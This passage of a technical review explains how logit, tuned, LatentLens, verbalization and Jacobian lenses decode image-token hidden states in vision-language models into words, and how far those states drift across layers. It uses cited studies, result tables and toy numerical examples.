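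An example from Veikherman and colleagues avoids this problem because the question comes after the image. They sampled five patches inside each of three objects and recorded the top word at every layer of LLaVA-1.6. The patches on a plate decoded to nothing useful in the early layers, then to "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers on. For a hat and a bowl, the object's name was already the top word in the earliest layers, and "red" and "glass" appeared later.

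This suggests that an attribute can become the top word without a prompt, though the evidence is only 15 patches. The early "hat" and "bowl" are also evidence against a general claim that the plain lens finds nothing in the first layers. The order in which the words appear is harder to interpret, because the hidden state may have represented the colour from the beginning, even when "red" was not the top word.

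Veikherman and colleagues also ran a larger test that doesn't require an attribute to be the top word. At every patch inside an object's box, they measured the share of alternatives that rank below the correct value. For a red hat, this is the share of the other ten colours that rank below "red". They averaged the shares over the patches at each layer and trained classifiers on these averages to separate attributes that annotators had marked as present from those marked as absent.

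| Attribute | AUC, LLaVA-1.6 | AUC, Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Material | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Shape | 0.91 | 0.87 |

These scores use a different standard from Wu and colleagues' much lower 20%. A patch gets a perfect score if "red" ranks 5,000th and the other ten colours rank lower, even though its top words wouldn't reveal that the hat is red. The classifiers also learned from labelled examples how much weight to give each layer. The results show that the vocabulary ranking contains information about attributes much more reliably than the top word does.

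Shape scores lowest in both models. Veikherman and colleagues suggest that this is because a patch from the middle of a wooden table shows its colour and grain but not whether the table is round, which depends on the outline. This is plausible, though the encoder mixes information between patches.

### Image tokens stay different from text tokens

Shukor and Cord (2024), in *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, found that image tokens stay distinct from text tokens rather than gradually turning into them, even though the logit lens produces readable words at image positions. In the residual stream, the cosine similarity between the average image token and the average text token was only about 0.1 to 0.15. Tokens of the same kind were much more similar to each other. Shukor and Cord kept the language model frozen and trained only the projector. Some of their models used image encoders trained without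 text, and others were variants of LLaVA-1.5.

Shukor and Cord also applied the logit lens to every token, but they compared whole distributions instead of looking up particular words. The distributions of image and text tokens became less similar in deeper layers. The text distributions changed a great deal between layers, more than the image distributions did.

Image tokens can sit in a region of their own and still decode to readable words. In a toy example with three dimensions, the unembedding row is (1, 0, 0) for "dog" and (0, 1, 0) for "grass", and every image token has a large third coordinate that text tokens lack. A dog patch is (2, 0, 5), a grass patch is (0, 2, 5), and a text token about a dog is (2, 0, 0). The dog patch has a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the grass patch but only 0.37 with the dog text token. Leaving normalisation aside, the lens still gives the dog patch a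 logit of 2 for "dog" and 0 for "grass", the same as for the text token. A fairly small part of the state can therefore determine which word the lens returns, while the rest separates image tokens from text tokens.

Consistent with this, Shukor and Cord report that image tokens enter with long vectors and that each layer adds a comparatively small update. The similarity between image and text is much higher inside the layers, before the model adds their outputs to the residual stream. It reaches 0.45 in one of their set-ups and 0.58 in another, with the highest values after attention. When they used the most similar pair of tokens from each image and its caption instead of averages, the similarity also rose with depth, especially in the middle layers. They call the effect implicit multimodal alignment because the models aren't explicitly trained to produce it, and they attribute it mainly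 to the architecture.

Wu and colleagues report a related result for 1,000 COCO photographs and their captions. In both LLaVA and Chameleon, a photograph's hidden states were more similar to those of its own caption than to those of other captions. They stress that neither model was explicitly trained to produce this similarity, unlike CLIP. This argument is weak for LLaVA because its image encoder is CLIP, which had already been trained to represent matching pictures and captions similarly. Chameleon is better evidence because it has no CLIP encoder.

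Alignment explains all of this more easily than reshaping does, but similarity scores can't rule out that some of the small updates carry associations learned from text.

### How well "middle layers" describes the depths

Researchers often say that image tokens become readable in the middle layers. The reported depths are more varied than this.

| Study | Model | What it measures | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
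| Neo and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 | Layer with the most exact class names | 25.7 of 33 on average |
| Neo and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-2B | Layer with the most exact class names | 25.1 of 29 on average |
| Wei and colleagues | Probably InstructBLIP | Recall of caption words | Rises over layers 10–32, then falls |
| Wu and colleagues | LLaVA | Correct colour as top word | Highest in the intermediate layers |
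| Veikherman and colleagues | LLaVA-1.6 | Top word at sampled patches | "Plate" from the middle layers, "hat" and "bowl" from the earliest |

Neo and colleagues appear to count the input as a layer in their totals. They name the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna as LLaVA's language model, but a total of 33 fits the 7-billion version. In their results, fitting words are most common about 80% of the way through LLaVA-1.5 and nearly 90% of the way through Qwen2-VL, which most people would call late layers. "Middle layers" better describes where these words start to become common, at least in LLaVA. Wei and colleagues' curve covers both stages. If their model has 40 layers, recall climbs between a quarter and four fifths of the way through.

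Averages also hide differences between patches. Suppose one patch switches to the correct word at layer 2, another at layer 14 and a third at layer 22. The average accuracy is 33% from layer 2, 67% from layer 14 and 100% from layer 22. With hundreds of patches, the average would rise smoothly even if every patch switched in a single layer. The plate, the hat and the bowl suggest that image tokens do differ in this way, so a gradual curve is poor evidence that individual patches develop gradually.

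The depth also varies with the property. When Veikherman and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each layer, scores generally improved towards the upper layers, but at different rates. In Qwen2.5-VL, material was already easy to recover in the early layers, while scores for colours and object names improved sharply near the end. In LLaVA-1.6, scores for object names rose more gradually. They conclude that there is no universal layer at which visual evidence becomes accessible.

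Wei and colleagues attribute the fall after layer 33 to the model preparing its output. Wu and colleagues' results on text partly support this, because the actual Chinese word overtakes its English translation only in the final layers. Those layers seem to turn a general meaning into the exact next token. An image position usually has no correct next token, so the same computation may replace "dog" with something unrelated to the picture.

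In Llama-3, the lens begins to give sensible words for Chinese text about halfway through the model. If image tokens often become readable at a similar depth, this may be because the layers there generally start to move states towards vocabulary rows, for text as well as images.

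## What training a tuned lens on image tokens adds

The logit lens finds few fitting words at image positions in the early layers, but it can miss content that is there. The tuned lens learns how each layer represents information, so it might find that content. Only one study seems to have trained a tuned lens on image tokens, and the lens's readings improved slightly in one model and got worse in three.

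### What the tuned lens fixed on text

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports several faults in the logit lens. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, two text-only language models, the lens's top word was often the word the model had just read. The lens also favoured some words regardless of the text. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average word probabilities differed from those of the final output by 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the average outputs of two Pythia models, one about 75 times the size of the other, differed by 0.0068 bits.

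By skipping the remaining layers, the logit lens in effect assumes that they add nothing to the state. If they add much the same vector to every state, zero is a poor guess, so Belrose and colleagues replaced it with a learned constant b. They also found that the directions along which states vary drift from layer to layer, and added a learned matrix to translate between them. Together these give an affine map for each layer, which they call a translator:

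tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h + Wh + b))

W and b start at zero, so before training the tuned lens is the logit lens. Training leaves the language model frozen and adjusts W and b to minimise the KL divergence from the final output:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log(p(v) / q(v)), summed over the vocabulary

Here p is the model's final output distribution at that position, and q is the tuned lens's distribution. The divergence is zero only when the two match.

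In the toy example of the quarter turn, dog patches started at (0, 1) and cat patches at (0, −1), and the logit lens gave each word a probability of 0.5. If the final output gives the correct word a probability of 0.88, the logit lens has a divergence of 0.47 bits from that output. A translator that swaps the two coordinates maps the dog patches to (1, 0) and the cat patches to (−1, 0). This reduces the divergence to zero, so the tuned lens shows the correct animal before the layer that makes the turn.

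On text, the tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted the next word better in all the models that Belrose and colleagues tested, which had up to 20 billion parameters. To check whether the lens relies on the same features as the model, they erased directions from Pythia-410M's hidden states one at a time and measured how much the lens output and the model's output changed. The two changes had a rank correlation of 0.89. Belrose and colleagues thought the method would probably work for other modalities too.

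### The test on image tokens

Krojer and colleagues followed this recipe for four of the models in which they had trained only a projector. These were the three on which the logit lens had done worst and the one on which it had done best. They fitted one translator per layer using only image tokens, about 1.15 million of them from 2,000 images. The scores are the percentage of image tokens for which a judge model found a fitting word, averaged over layers.

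| Language model and encoder | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 + SigLIP | 7.1 | 8.9 | +1.8 |
| Llama-3 + DINOv2 | 7.2 | 6.4 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2 + SigLIP | 10.8 | 7.4 | −3.4 |
| OLMo + CLIP | 34.3 | 25.2 | −9.1 |

The two smallest changes may be noise. In their main evaluation, Krojer and colleagues judged 100 patches at each of nine layers. If they did the same here, a change of 1.8 points is about 16 judgements out of 900.

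The average fall of 9.1 percentage points for OLMo + CLIP is harder to dismiss, and it combines two opposite effects. The tuned lens found fitting words more often than the logit lens in the early layers, but 31 to 44 percentage points less often in layers 24 to 31. Three of the nine layers from the main evaluation lie in that range. If the tuned-lens test used the same nine layers, the other six must have gained about 2 to 8 points on average.

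The low scores don't mean that the image tokens lack nameable content, because LatentLens scores between 62% and 77% on the same four models.

### Why training could make the readings worse

The training target is a likely reason for the fall. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, which at a text position is a trained prediction of the next word. At an image position, the loss never scores that output and no later computation uses it, so the lens learns to imitate an output that the model was never trained to make meaningful.

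In the toy example, training a lens to match the final output can make it worse at identifying what is in a patch. At a late layer, the dog patches are at (1, 0) and the cat patches are at (−1, 0), so the logit lens gives the correct word a probability of 0.88. Suppose the last layer then overwrites this difference, and the final output gives each word 0.5 at every patch. The logit lens then has a divergence of 0.63 bits from the final output. A translator that sets the first coordinate to zero removes all of this divergence, but it also lowers the correct word's probability from 0.88 to 0.5, so the lens output no longer distinguishes dog patches from cat patches.

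This can happen even when the final output is meaningful, because the output may reflect something other than the patch's content, such as which word would come next. At the patch with the printed word "couch", the logit lens returned "potato", and a translator fitted to the final output could learn to give such continuations at earlier layers as well. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a similar change in text, where readings in the last few layers switch from the concepts the model is working with to the predicted next token.

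Training toward the final output could also explain the early gains. A perfect tuned lens would return the final output at every layer, so its readings would be equally accurate at every layer. If the final output fit the image at, say, 25% of patches, training would raise the share of fitting words in early layers, where the logit lens finds fewer, and lower it in late ones. For the OLMo models, the logit lens finds fitting words at 60–80% of patches in layers 24 and 30, so the share there could drop a lot.

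Krojer and colleagues report the collapse without testing its cause, so this explanation is an inference. The collapse extends to layer 31, which is apparently the state just before the last of OLMo's 32 layers. At the last layer, the untrained lens would already match the target exactly and have nothing to learn. The explanation therefore implies that, if the tuned lens matched its target well, the last layer alone made the image tokens more than 30 points less readable. That is a large drop for one layer, though Belrose and colleagues found that the directions along which text states vary often change sharply at the last layer.

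The main alternative explanation for the collapse is poor training. Belrose and colleagues trained each lens for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens, or about 65.5 million tokens, which is 57 times as many as the image test used. For states with 4,096 numbers, each translator has about 16.8 million adjustable values, so it could fit details of the 2,000 images that don't hold for new ones. A badly fitted translator could produce the collapse, but too few training steps would not explain it, because a barely trained translator stays close to the logit lens.

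Krojer and colleagues also measured very long vectors at image positions, with lengths above 100,000 in some of the Llama-3 and Qwen2 models. Adding a learned constant of ordinary size hardly changes such a vector, so this part of the correction may have had little effect in those models. Vector length can't easily explain the fall for OLMo, whose image-token vectors are much shorter.

### Tests with other targets

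The simplest test, which needs no training, is to give the final outputs at image positions to the same judge. If these outputs named the patches as well as layer 30 does, the target would not be the problem. If they were much worse, a researcher could then measure the KL divergence on new images, which Krojer and colleagues do not report. A small divergence together with poor readings would suggest that the problem is the target, while a large divergence would suggest that it is the training.

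Researchers could also change the target and keep everything else the same:

- **A late but readable layer.** The translators for earlier layers could aim at the logit lens distribution from layer 24 or 30. If their readings improved, the final output was a bad target. This target also has errors, and the translators would copy them.
- **Caption words.** These describe the picture, but a caption doesn't say which patch shows what. A translator rewarded for producing "dog" at every patch of a captioned photograph has no reason to keep the word on the dog.
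- **Region labels.** Labels for each patch solve the location problem, but they turn the translator into something close to a linear probe.
- **Final outputs at text positions.** A lens trained on text has a meaningful target, and the language model in these experiments is frozen, so the same lens could be tried on image tokens. Belrose and colleagues found that a lens trained on LLaMA also works well on Vicuna, LLaVA's language model, which suggests that this would be possible for LLaVA too. However, image tokens occupy a different region from text tokens, and a map fitted in one region may not hold in the other.

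*Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead changes the model, by adding a loss at the image positions that is lower when the logit lens decodes a patch to a word for what that region shows. In a model trained this way, the output at image positions might be a sensible target for a tuned lens. If a tuned lens worked there but failed on the same model trained without the extra loss, that would be good evidence for the explanation. But such a model can't show what ordinary models do, because the extra loss trains it to produce those words.

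### What a translator may add

Even a tuned lens that scores well at image positions may output words for things the layer's state doesn't represent. Suppose the training photographs often show dogs on grass, and the final output at the grass patches is often "dog". A translator for an early layer can lower its loss by turning the features of grass into "dog". It will then return "dog" for an empty lawn. The word comes from a real correlation that the translator learned from the training photographs, and the state at that layer may represent only grass.

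The learned constant b can also produce words without using the state. If "photo" is a common final output at image positions, b can raise its score at all of them. One way to check for both problems is to train a second translator on mismatched pairs, with states from one image and final outputs from another. Any words this translator still returns don't depend on the match between an image and its output.

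A linear probe is trained to predict labels, which is an advantage at image positions, where a label such as "dog" is meaningful whether or not the model's final output is. A tuned lens is trained only to match that output. Belrose and colleagues, citing Hewitt and Liang, argue that this makes it less likely than a probe to pick up information the model never uses, because its training doesn't reward learning anything beyond what the model has learned.

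This argument is weaker for image tokens. A lens can match the final output at an image patch, which is unused, and still miss the information that passes from the patch to the answer positions in earlier layers. The erasure test would also need a different measure, namely whether erasing a direction at an image position changes the model's answer about the picture, since a change in the output at the patch would prove little.

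Smaller translators would be less able to add structure that is not in the hidden states. To make lenses practical to train for large models, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, replace the full matrix with a low-rank one, which cuts the number of trained values by up to 98.4%. The same change might suit image tokens. For states of 4,096 numbers, a rank-32 matrix has about 262,000 values instead of 16.8 million, so it would be less likely to overfit 2,000 images, though it would not correct a bad training target.

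### A learned lens that leaves out the image outputs

Gurnee and colleagues' Jacobian lens avoids the target problem in a different way. It asks how a small change to a hidden state would, on average, change the last layer's states at the same position and at later ones. The Jacobian ∂h(t′, L)/∂h(t, l) is a matrix that answers this for one pair of positions, t and t′. Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and over 1,000 text prompts to get one matrix J for each layer, then decode:

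Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(Jh))

This lens has the same form as the tuned lens, with J in place of I + W and no constant. But J is measured from the model's own sensitivities, not fitted to match the final output. J also includes effects on later positions, so the lens suits image tokens, whose purpose is to influence the text that follows. On text, its readings are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers.

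Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, adapted this lens to vision-language models, including Qwen3-VL-8B. They estimated J from questions and answers about images. They counted only effects on text positions, because the model "produces no output" at image positions and because image tokens are so numerous that effects on them would swamp effects on the text. The first reason agrees with the argument about the tuned lens's target, but it explains a design choice and doesn't test that argument.

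When the lens J was applied to h, the average of a picture's image tokens inside the language model, words such as "photo" and "image" tended to come top for almost every picture. Subtracting μ, the average of h over a set of ordinary photographs, and decoding J(h − μ) tended to remove these uninformative words and, for a photograph of a bicycle, to rank "bicycle" much higher. Since J(h − μ) = Jh − Jμ, this adds a constant, as the tuned lens does, but one chosen to remove what all pictures share. Nothing in a tuned lens's training favours removing "photo" if the final output contains it too.

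These readings show that a lens with a more suitable target can recover an object's name from image tokens. They don't show that the tuned lens failed because of its target, since the models, the averaging method and the subtraction also differ. Averaging a picture's tokens discards their locations, so a correct reading of "bicycle" doesn't show that the word came from the patches containing the bicycle.

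In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) also use Jacobian-lens directions with Qwen3-VL, but they add them to patches at the end of the vision encoder to change which object the model reports. This intervention on the encoder's output does not show what a trained lens would read from image tokens inside the language model.

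## Readings with other lenses that find words in the first layers

The logit lens finds few fitting words in the first layers, perhaps only because the unembedding matrix is the wrong comparison for those layers' states. Some newer methods that use other comparisons find fitting words as early as layer 0, before the language model has processed the image.

### How LatentLens works

LatentLens compares image tokens with hidden states that the same language model produces when it reads text. Krojer and colleagues argue that this is more natural than comparing them with a vocabulary matrix. The matrix has one fixed row per entry, whereas a word's hidden state changes from layer to layer and depends on the words before it.

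To build the reference set, Krojer and colleagues ran 2.99 million phrases from Visual Genome through the language model as plain text. Visual Genome is a collection of photographs with descriptions of individual regions, such as "the door of a pickup truck". At each token, the researchers stored the hidden state from eight layers: 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 24 and two near the end. They kept at most 20 states per vocabulary entry in each layer. The phrases use about 27,000 different entries, so the set holds at most about 4.3 million states.

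To read an image token, LatentLens computes the cosine similarity between its hidden state h and every stored vector r:

cos(h, r) = h · r / (‖h‖ ‖r‖)

It then returns the phrases behind the closest vectors, with the matching word marked. The stored vectors can come from any of the eight layers, so an image token at layer 0 may match a word's state from layer 8. For a patch on a church tower, one result was "clocks" in the phrase "large tower with clocks". Because of the causal mask, the stored state for "clocks" depends on the words before it but not on those after it. In a sample of 50 successful readings, Krojer and colleagues found that the preceding words improved the description in 64% of cases and were misleading in 8%.

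In the toy example of the quarter turn, the dog patches started at (0, 1), where the logit lens gave "dog" and "cat" a probability of 0.5 each. Suppose that in some middle layer the model's state for "dog" in "a brown dog" is (0.2, 1) and its state for "cat" in "a sleeping cat" is (0.2, −1). The dog patch has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the stored "dog" state and −0.98 with the stored "cat" state. LatentLens therefore returns "dog" at a layer where the logit lens can't separate the two words.

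### How the judge decides whether a word fits

GPT-5 scores the readings. It receives the image with a red box around the patch and its eight neighbours, a close-up of the box, and the top five words from one lens. For LatentLens it sees only the matching words, not the phrases. This makes the comparison with the other lenses fairer, and the phrases had also made its verdicts inconsistent. An image token counts as interpretable if at least one of the five words does any of the following:

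- names something visible in the box
- expresses a related idea, such as an activity or a mood
- names something elsewhere in the picture

Krojer and colleagues checked the judge against their own annotations of 1,020 readings and found agreement on 84.4%. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the judge and the annotators gave their verdicts independently at the same overall rates. The reported kappa of 0.68 implies a p_e of about 0.51. This is good agreement for such a loose task, though about one in six of the judge's verdicts differs from the annotators'.

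The bigger problem is that the standard is lenient. The most common words accepted as related ideas were "foreground", "background" and "backdrop", which fit some patch in almost any photograph. Roughly 65–75% of all the words judged to fit name something visible.

Two control experiments, both with CLIP and the language model OLMo, suggest how much generic words could raise the LatentLens score. In one, Krojer and colleagues trained the projector on whether an object was at the top or the bottom of the picture, rather than on captions. LatentLens still scored about 38%, but the words that passed were the same few generic ones, such as "upper" and "outside". In the other, they stopped caption training after 100 steps, and the score was 12%, compared with 72% for the fully trained projector. A reference set full of visual words therefore doesn't produce fitting words by itself, but we may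 learn little from a score of 30% or 40% about what individual patches contain.

### Scores across 15 models

In nine of the 15 models, Krojer and colleagues trained only the projector. They paired each of three language models (OLMo, Qwen2 and Llama-3) with each of three vision encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2). The other six are publicly available models. Averaged over all models and layers, LatentLens found fitting words for 68% of image tokens, the embedding lens for 32% and the logit lens for 24%. (The tuned lens did no better overall than the logit lens on the four models they tried it on.)

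In almost all of the nine trained models, LatentLens finds fitting words for 60–85% of image tokens at every layer, including layer 0. The logit lens stays below 25% in the lower layers of all nine. For the embedding lens, the share depends heavily on the language model. It is 34–62% in the OLMo models from layer 0 on, 20–50% in the Llama-3 models, and less than 20% in the Qwen2 models. The earlier view that input embeddings rarely explain image tokens therefore holds for Qwen2 but not for OLMo.

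Even in OLMo, the matches are weak. With CLIP as the encoder, the cosine similarity between an image token and its nearest input embedding was typically between 0.07 and 0.15. In 4,096 dimensions, the closest of 50,000 random vectors would have a similarity of about 0.07. Real embeddings aren't random, so this is only a rough baseline, but it suggests that the weakest matches could arise by chance. The best LatentLens matches at layer 16 are stronger, at about 0.15 to 0.4.

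DINOv2's image tokens are about as readable as those from CLIP and SigLIP, which is surprising because DINOv2 learned from images without any text. The connection to words must therefore come from the projector, which learned from captions. But the projector can't have done much of the recognition, because the LatentLens score changed by only 0.2 percentage points when Krojer and colleagues replaced it with a single matrix for CLIP and OLMo. This agrees with what Merullo and colleagues found for captions.

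Readable image tokens don't guarantee good captions. The DINOv2 models scored 4.3 to 4.5 out of 10 for caption quality, while the others scored 6.6 to 7.1.

The scores for the public models vary more:

| Model | Average LatentLens score |
|---|---|
| Molmo-7B-D | 86% |
| Molmo-72B | 78% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B | 55–62% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 33–35% |

The last two models are large, but size alone can't explain their low scores, because Molmo-72B is larger and does well. Their scores are no higher than that of the projector that had learned only "top" and "bottom". Another lens shows that many image tokens in LLaVA-NeXT-34B do have nameable content, so a low score here doesn't mean that such content is mostly missing.

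### The verbalization lens

The verbalization lens uses the model's own attention heads to translate from image to word. Each attention layer has several parallel heads, and each head determines which earlier positions it copies information from. If a head attends only to a position with hidden state h, it adds W_O W_V h to the attending position. The value matrix W_V maps h to a shorter vector, and the output matrix W_O maps that vector back to the width of the residual stream.

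In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) first looked for the heads that models use to read text in images. They printed random English words over photographs and asked four models to transcribe them. Just before the model answered, they applied the logit lens to each head's output and recorded the probability of the correct word. Most heads that gave the correct word a high probability were in late layers. When they replaced the outputs of the top 10% of heads with average outputs, the models could no longer transcribe the words. Doing the same to an equal number of random heads from late layers had less effect.

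These heads handle more than text. In one image, two heads in Qwen3-VL-2B attended to a subtitle when the task was transcription, and to a mouse when the task was to name the animal. When Feucht and colleagues forced the top 10% of heads in Qwen3-VL-8B to attend to a bird's wing, the model answered "feathers".

Redirecting attention in this way takes a new run of the model for every patch. To avoid this, they added up the matrices of the selected heads, which for Qwen3-VL-8B means 115 heads out of 1,152, and decoded the result:

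L = Σ W_O W_V, summed over the selected heads

verbalization lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(Lh))

This is an approximation because it applies heads from late layers to hidden states from any layer and sends their combined output straight to the vocabulary, without the processing that would normally follow.

In the toy example, suppose a head reads the second coordinate and writes it to the first. L then moves the patches as the tuned lens's translator did, so the lens gives each correct word a probability of 0.88, although the patches' states haven't changed. A model with such a head doesn't need to turn the state at the image position towards "dog", because the head turns the information in that direction when copying it to the answer. The logit lens could then fail at that patch in every layer even though the model answered correctly.

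In all four models, the verbalization lens finds words that fit the image at layer 0. For a photograph with clouds and the printed word "PATHWAY", it decodes Molmo2-7B's image tokens to words such as "cloud", "grass", "gravel" and "pathway", while the plain logit lens gives unrelated words such as "Barnett" and "kitty". Some readings are less specific, such as "distance", which appears at about a dozen patches.

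Feucht and colleagues also compared their lens with LatentLens, using the same kind of GPT-5 judge. They took one patch from each of 100 COCO photographs and read it at six layers. On LLaVA-NeXT-34B, the verbalization lens scored 40.5 percentage points higher on average, mainly because LatentLens did badly in the early and middle layers. On the other three models, the two lenses scored about the same. The low LatentLens score for LLaVA-NeXT-34B is therefore largely a failure of that lens. The same may be true of Qwen2.5-VL-32B, but the comparison did not include that model.

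### Images made to match a word

*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* works in the opposite direction, from a word to a picture. It takes the hidden state that Gemma 3 4B produces for a word such as "Jupiter" and subtracts the average state for 100 other words to isolate what is specific to Jupiter. An optimiser then starts from a plain grey image and adjusts its pixels over 600 steps to make the image-token states more similar to the word's state at a chosen layer. If GPT-5, which plays no part in the optimisation, recognises Jupiter in the finished picture, the image and the word must have something in common at that layer.

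When the question named the category, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals, about half of the activities and about 70% of the seasons in images made to match layer 1. The result for seasons is weaker than it looks, because a random guess among four seasons is right 25% of the time. GPT-5 recognised almost none of the famous people or nationalities, even with the category named. Without the category, it recognised about 45% of the animals and did not reliably recognise anything in the other categories.

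Some of the images contain the written word instead of a picture of the thing. These matches between image and text show that the printed word "kettle" resembles the typed one, but not that a picture of a kettle does. Many of the objects and cities that GPT-5 recognised without a hint appeared as written words.

In a simpler test, the study compared the states for "apple" and "orange" with 100 real photographs of each fruit. In Gemma's early layers, each word was more similar to photographs of the correct fruit. In the middle layers, both words were more similar to random noise than to either fruit, and the synthesised images were also almost never recognisable. InternVL 3 8B, the other model in the study, had neither problem. When only the most similar patch was counted, each word was still more similar to the correct fruit in Gemma's middle layers, so the failure seems to come from averaging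 over patches, at least for the photographs.

These experiments use no unembedding matrix, no stored phrases and no weights from late heads, so they are independent evidence that image and text representations match early. But they begin at layer 1, after the language model has processed the image once. They also mostly show only that some image can match a word. The experiment with apples and oranges is the only one that directly tests whether ordinary photographs do.

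### What words at layer 0 imply about timing

If a lens can recover "dog" from an image token at layer 0, the token already contained the information that separates dogs from other things before the language model processed it. So even if the logit lens first returns "dog" at layer 16, that doesn't show that the concept first appeared there.

OLMo with CLIP is the clearest case. LatentLens scores 71% in layers 0 and 1 and averages 71% in the deeper layers. Across the same layers, the logit lens score rises from below 25% to between 60% and 80%. If the layers were gradually identifying the objects, the LatentLens score should rise too. Checkpoints from the projector's training also suggest that readable content starts at the input. After 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps, LatentLens already scored 67% in layers 0 and 1 but only 17% deeper in the model.

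Fan, Tong and colleagues provide separate support in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* Using their own probing tool, they found that about 60% of image tokens carry meaningful information, including objects, colours and printed text, before they enter the language model. Removing the other 40% did not hurt performance. If the proportion is similar in the models that Krojer and colleagues trained, a LatentLens score well above 60% must include words for some tokens that contribute almost nothing.

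A lookup among many stored vectors, such as LatentLens, can make distinctions that no linear probe can. In the earlier example with dogs at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and cats at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), linear probes recovered nothing, but a lookup with one labelled vector for each point would always be correct. The richer reference set may therefore explain some of LatentLens's success, but its size can't be the main reason for the advantage over the logit lens. Krojer and colleagues tested the effect of size on three models by discarding most of the stored vectors at random. The average score was 72% with the full set, 67% with 1% of it and 58% with 0.1%. The smallest set has at most about 4,300 vectors, far fewer than the number of vocabulary entries available to the logit lens.

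The kind of reference probably matters more. Phrases about photographs contain mostly visual words, whereas the logit lens can return fragments of computer code and often does in early layers. LatentLens also completes word fragments from their phrases before the judge sees them. Limiting the logit lens to words that occur in Visual Genome would show how much of the gap the difference in vocabulary explains. Krojer and colleagues have released a more general set of stored states that would allow the reverse test.

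Still, this objection can't account for all of the early readings. The reference set comes from text alone and is the same for every photograph, so it can favour visual words in general but can't determine which patch is read as a clock. When the words change correctly from patch to patch, the difference must come from the image tokens.

The verbalization lens is more open to the objection that some of what it finds comes from the lens itself. Its matrix L consists of weights, mostly from late layers, that the model learned in training on images and text, and those weights may contain associations of their own. If the lens returned "Paris" for a tower at layer 0, the association with the city might come from L. This matters less for words such as "cloud", because L is a linear map and can't separate clouds from trees unless their states already differ. In tests on COCO, a random selection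 of heads brought no consistent improvement over the plain logit lens. The choice of heads therefore matters, but this test doesn't measure how much the chosen heads add.

In all four models that Feucht and colleagues studied, the vision encoder was trained together with the language model. The encoder may therefore have learned to produce what the late heads can read, in which case the language model influenced the content at layer 0 during training. LatentLens also finds words at layer 0 in the nine models with a frozen encoder and a frozen language model, where the encoder could not have adapted in this way.

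Finding a word with either lens doesn't by itself prove that the model uses that word. Krojer and colleagues say they don't know whether the LatentLens readings influence the model's output. Feucht and colleagues have some evidence that their readings do, since editing image tokens using L changed what two Qwen3-VL models described.

The argument from layer 0 also applies only to the kinds of words the lenses find there, mostly names of visible objects, colours and materials. The reshaping account could still be right about associations that the language model adds later. If so, abstract words should become more common in later layers. In the nine models with a frozen language model, the share of fitting words that name something visible stayed nearly constant across the layers. In Qwen2-VL-7B, whose language model also learned from images, the share ranged from 62% to 78% and was lowest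 in the last two layers, where words for related ideas became more common. The change is small and comes from only 100 patches per layer, but it is in the direction the reshaping account predicts.

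## How far image-token states change inside the language model

Other lenses decode image tokens into words at layer 0, so the language model may not need to change the tokens much. The most direct way to measure how much it changes them is to compare each hidden state with the vector that entered the model.

### Drift with and without a frozen language model

Drift is how far a token's hidden state has moved from its own input vector. Krojer and colleagues measured it with cosine similarity, averaged over tokens:

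similarity(l) = average over i of cos(h(i, l), h(i, 0))

A value of 1 means the direction hasn't changed. In the nine models with a frozen language model, image tokens often stay above 0.8 through the middle layers, while text tokens often fall below 0.4 by layer 4.

An image token's state can change considerably and still have a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its input, although Krojer and colleagues call the image tokens' drift minor. At that similarity, the state has 0.8 of its length along the input direction and 0.6 perpendicular to it, so 36% of its squared length is perpendicular to the input. At a similarity of 0.4, that share is 84%.

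The average may also hide differences between tokens. In LLaVA-1.5, Fan and colleagues found that about 30% of image tokens are nearly identical in every photograph and have no recognisable meaning. These "dead" tokens barely change inside the language model, while the others change substantially. If 30% of a model's tokens stay at a similarity of 0.99 and the overall average is 0.8, the rest average about 0.72. Krojer and colleagues' models may also have such groups. In several of them, the distribution of similarity between image tokens and their nearest text states at layer 16 has two peaks, at about 0.15–0.2 and 0.35–0.4.

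The results are very different for Qwen2-VL-7B, whose training also changed the language model and the vision encoder. The similarity of its image tokens to their input falls from 0.96 in the early layers to 0.10 at the end. For its text tokens, the similarity starts at 0.15 and stays low. The image tokens therefore change later than the text tokens but end up about as far from their input.

We can't tell whether joint training is what lets the language model reshape the image tokens, because Qwen2-VL also prepares its image tokens differently and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. A better test would measure drift in two copies of one model, with the language model frozen in only one of them.

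### Why drift can't separate rotation from new content

In the quarter-turn toy example, the state of a dog patch moves from (0, 1) to (1, 0). Its similarity to the input drops to 0, but a linear probe can separate dogs from cats equally well before and after the turn.

A layer can also reshape a state with little drift. Suppose a dog patch has the state (1, 0, 0, 10), where the first coordinate stands for "dog", the third for "leash", and the fourth affects no word. A layer adds (0, 0, 2, 0). The lens's top word changes from "dog" to "leash", so the layer has added an association, but the cosine similarity between the two states is 0.98. The amount of drift therefore doesn't show whether a layer has only aligned a state or also reshaped it.

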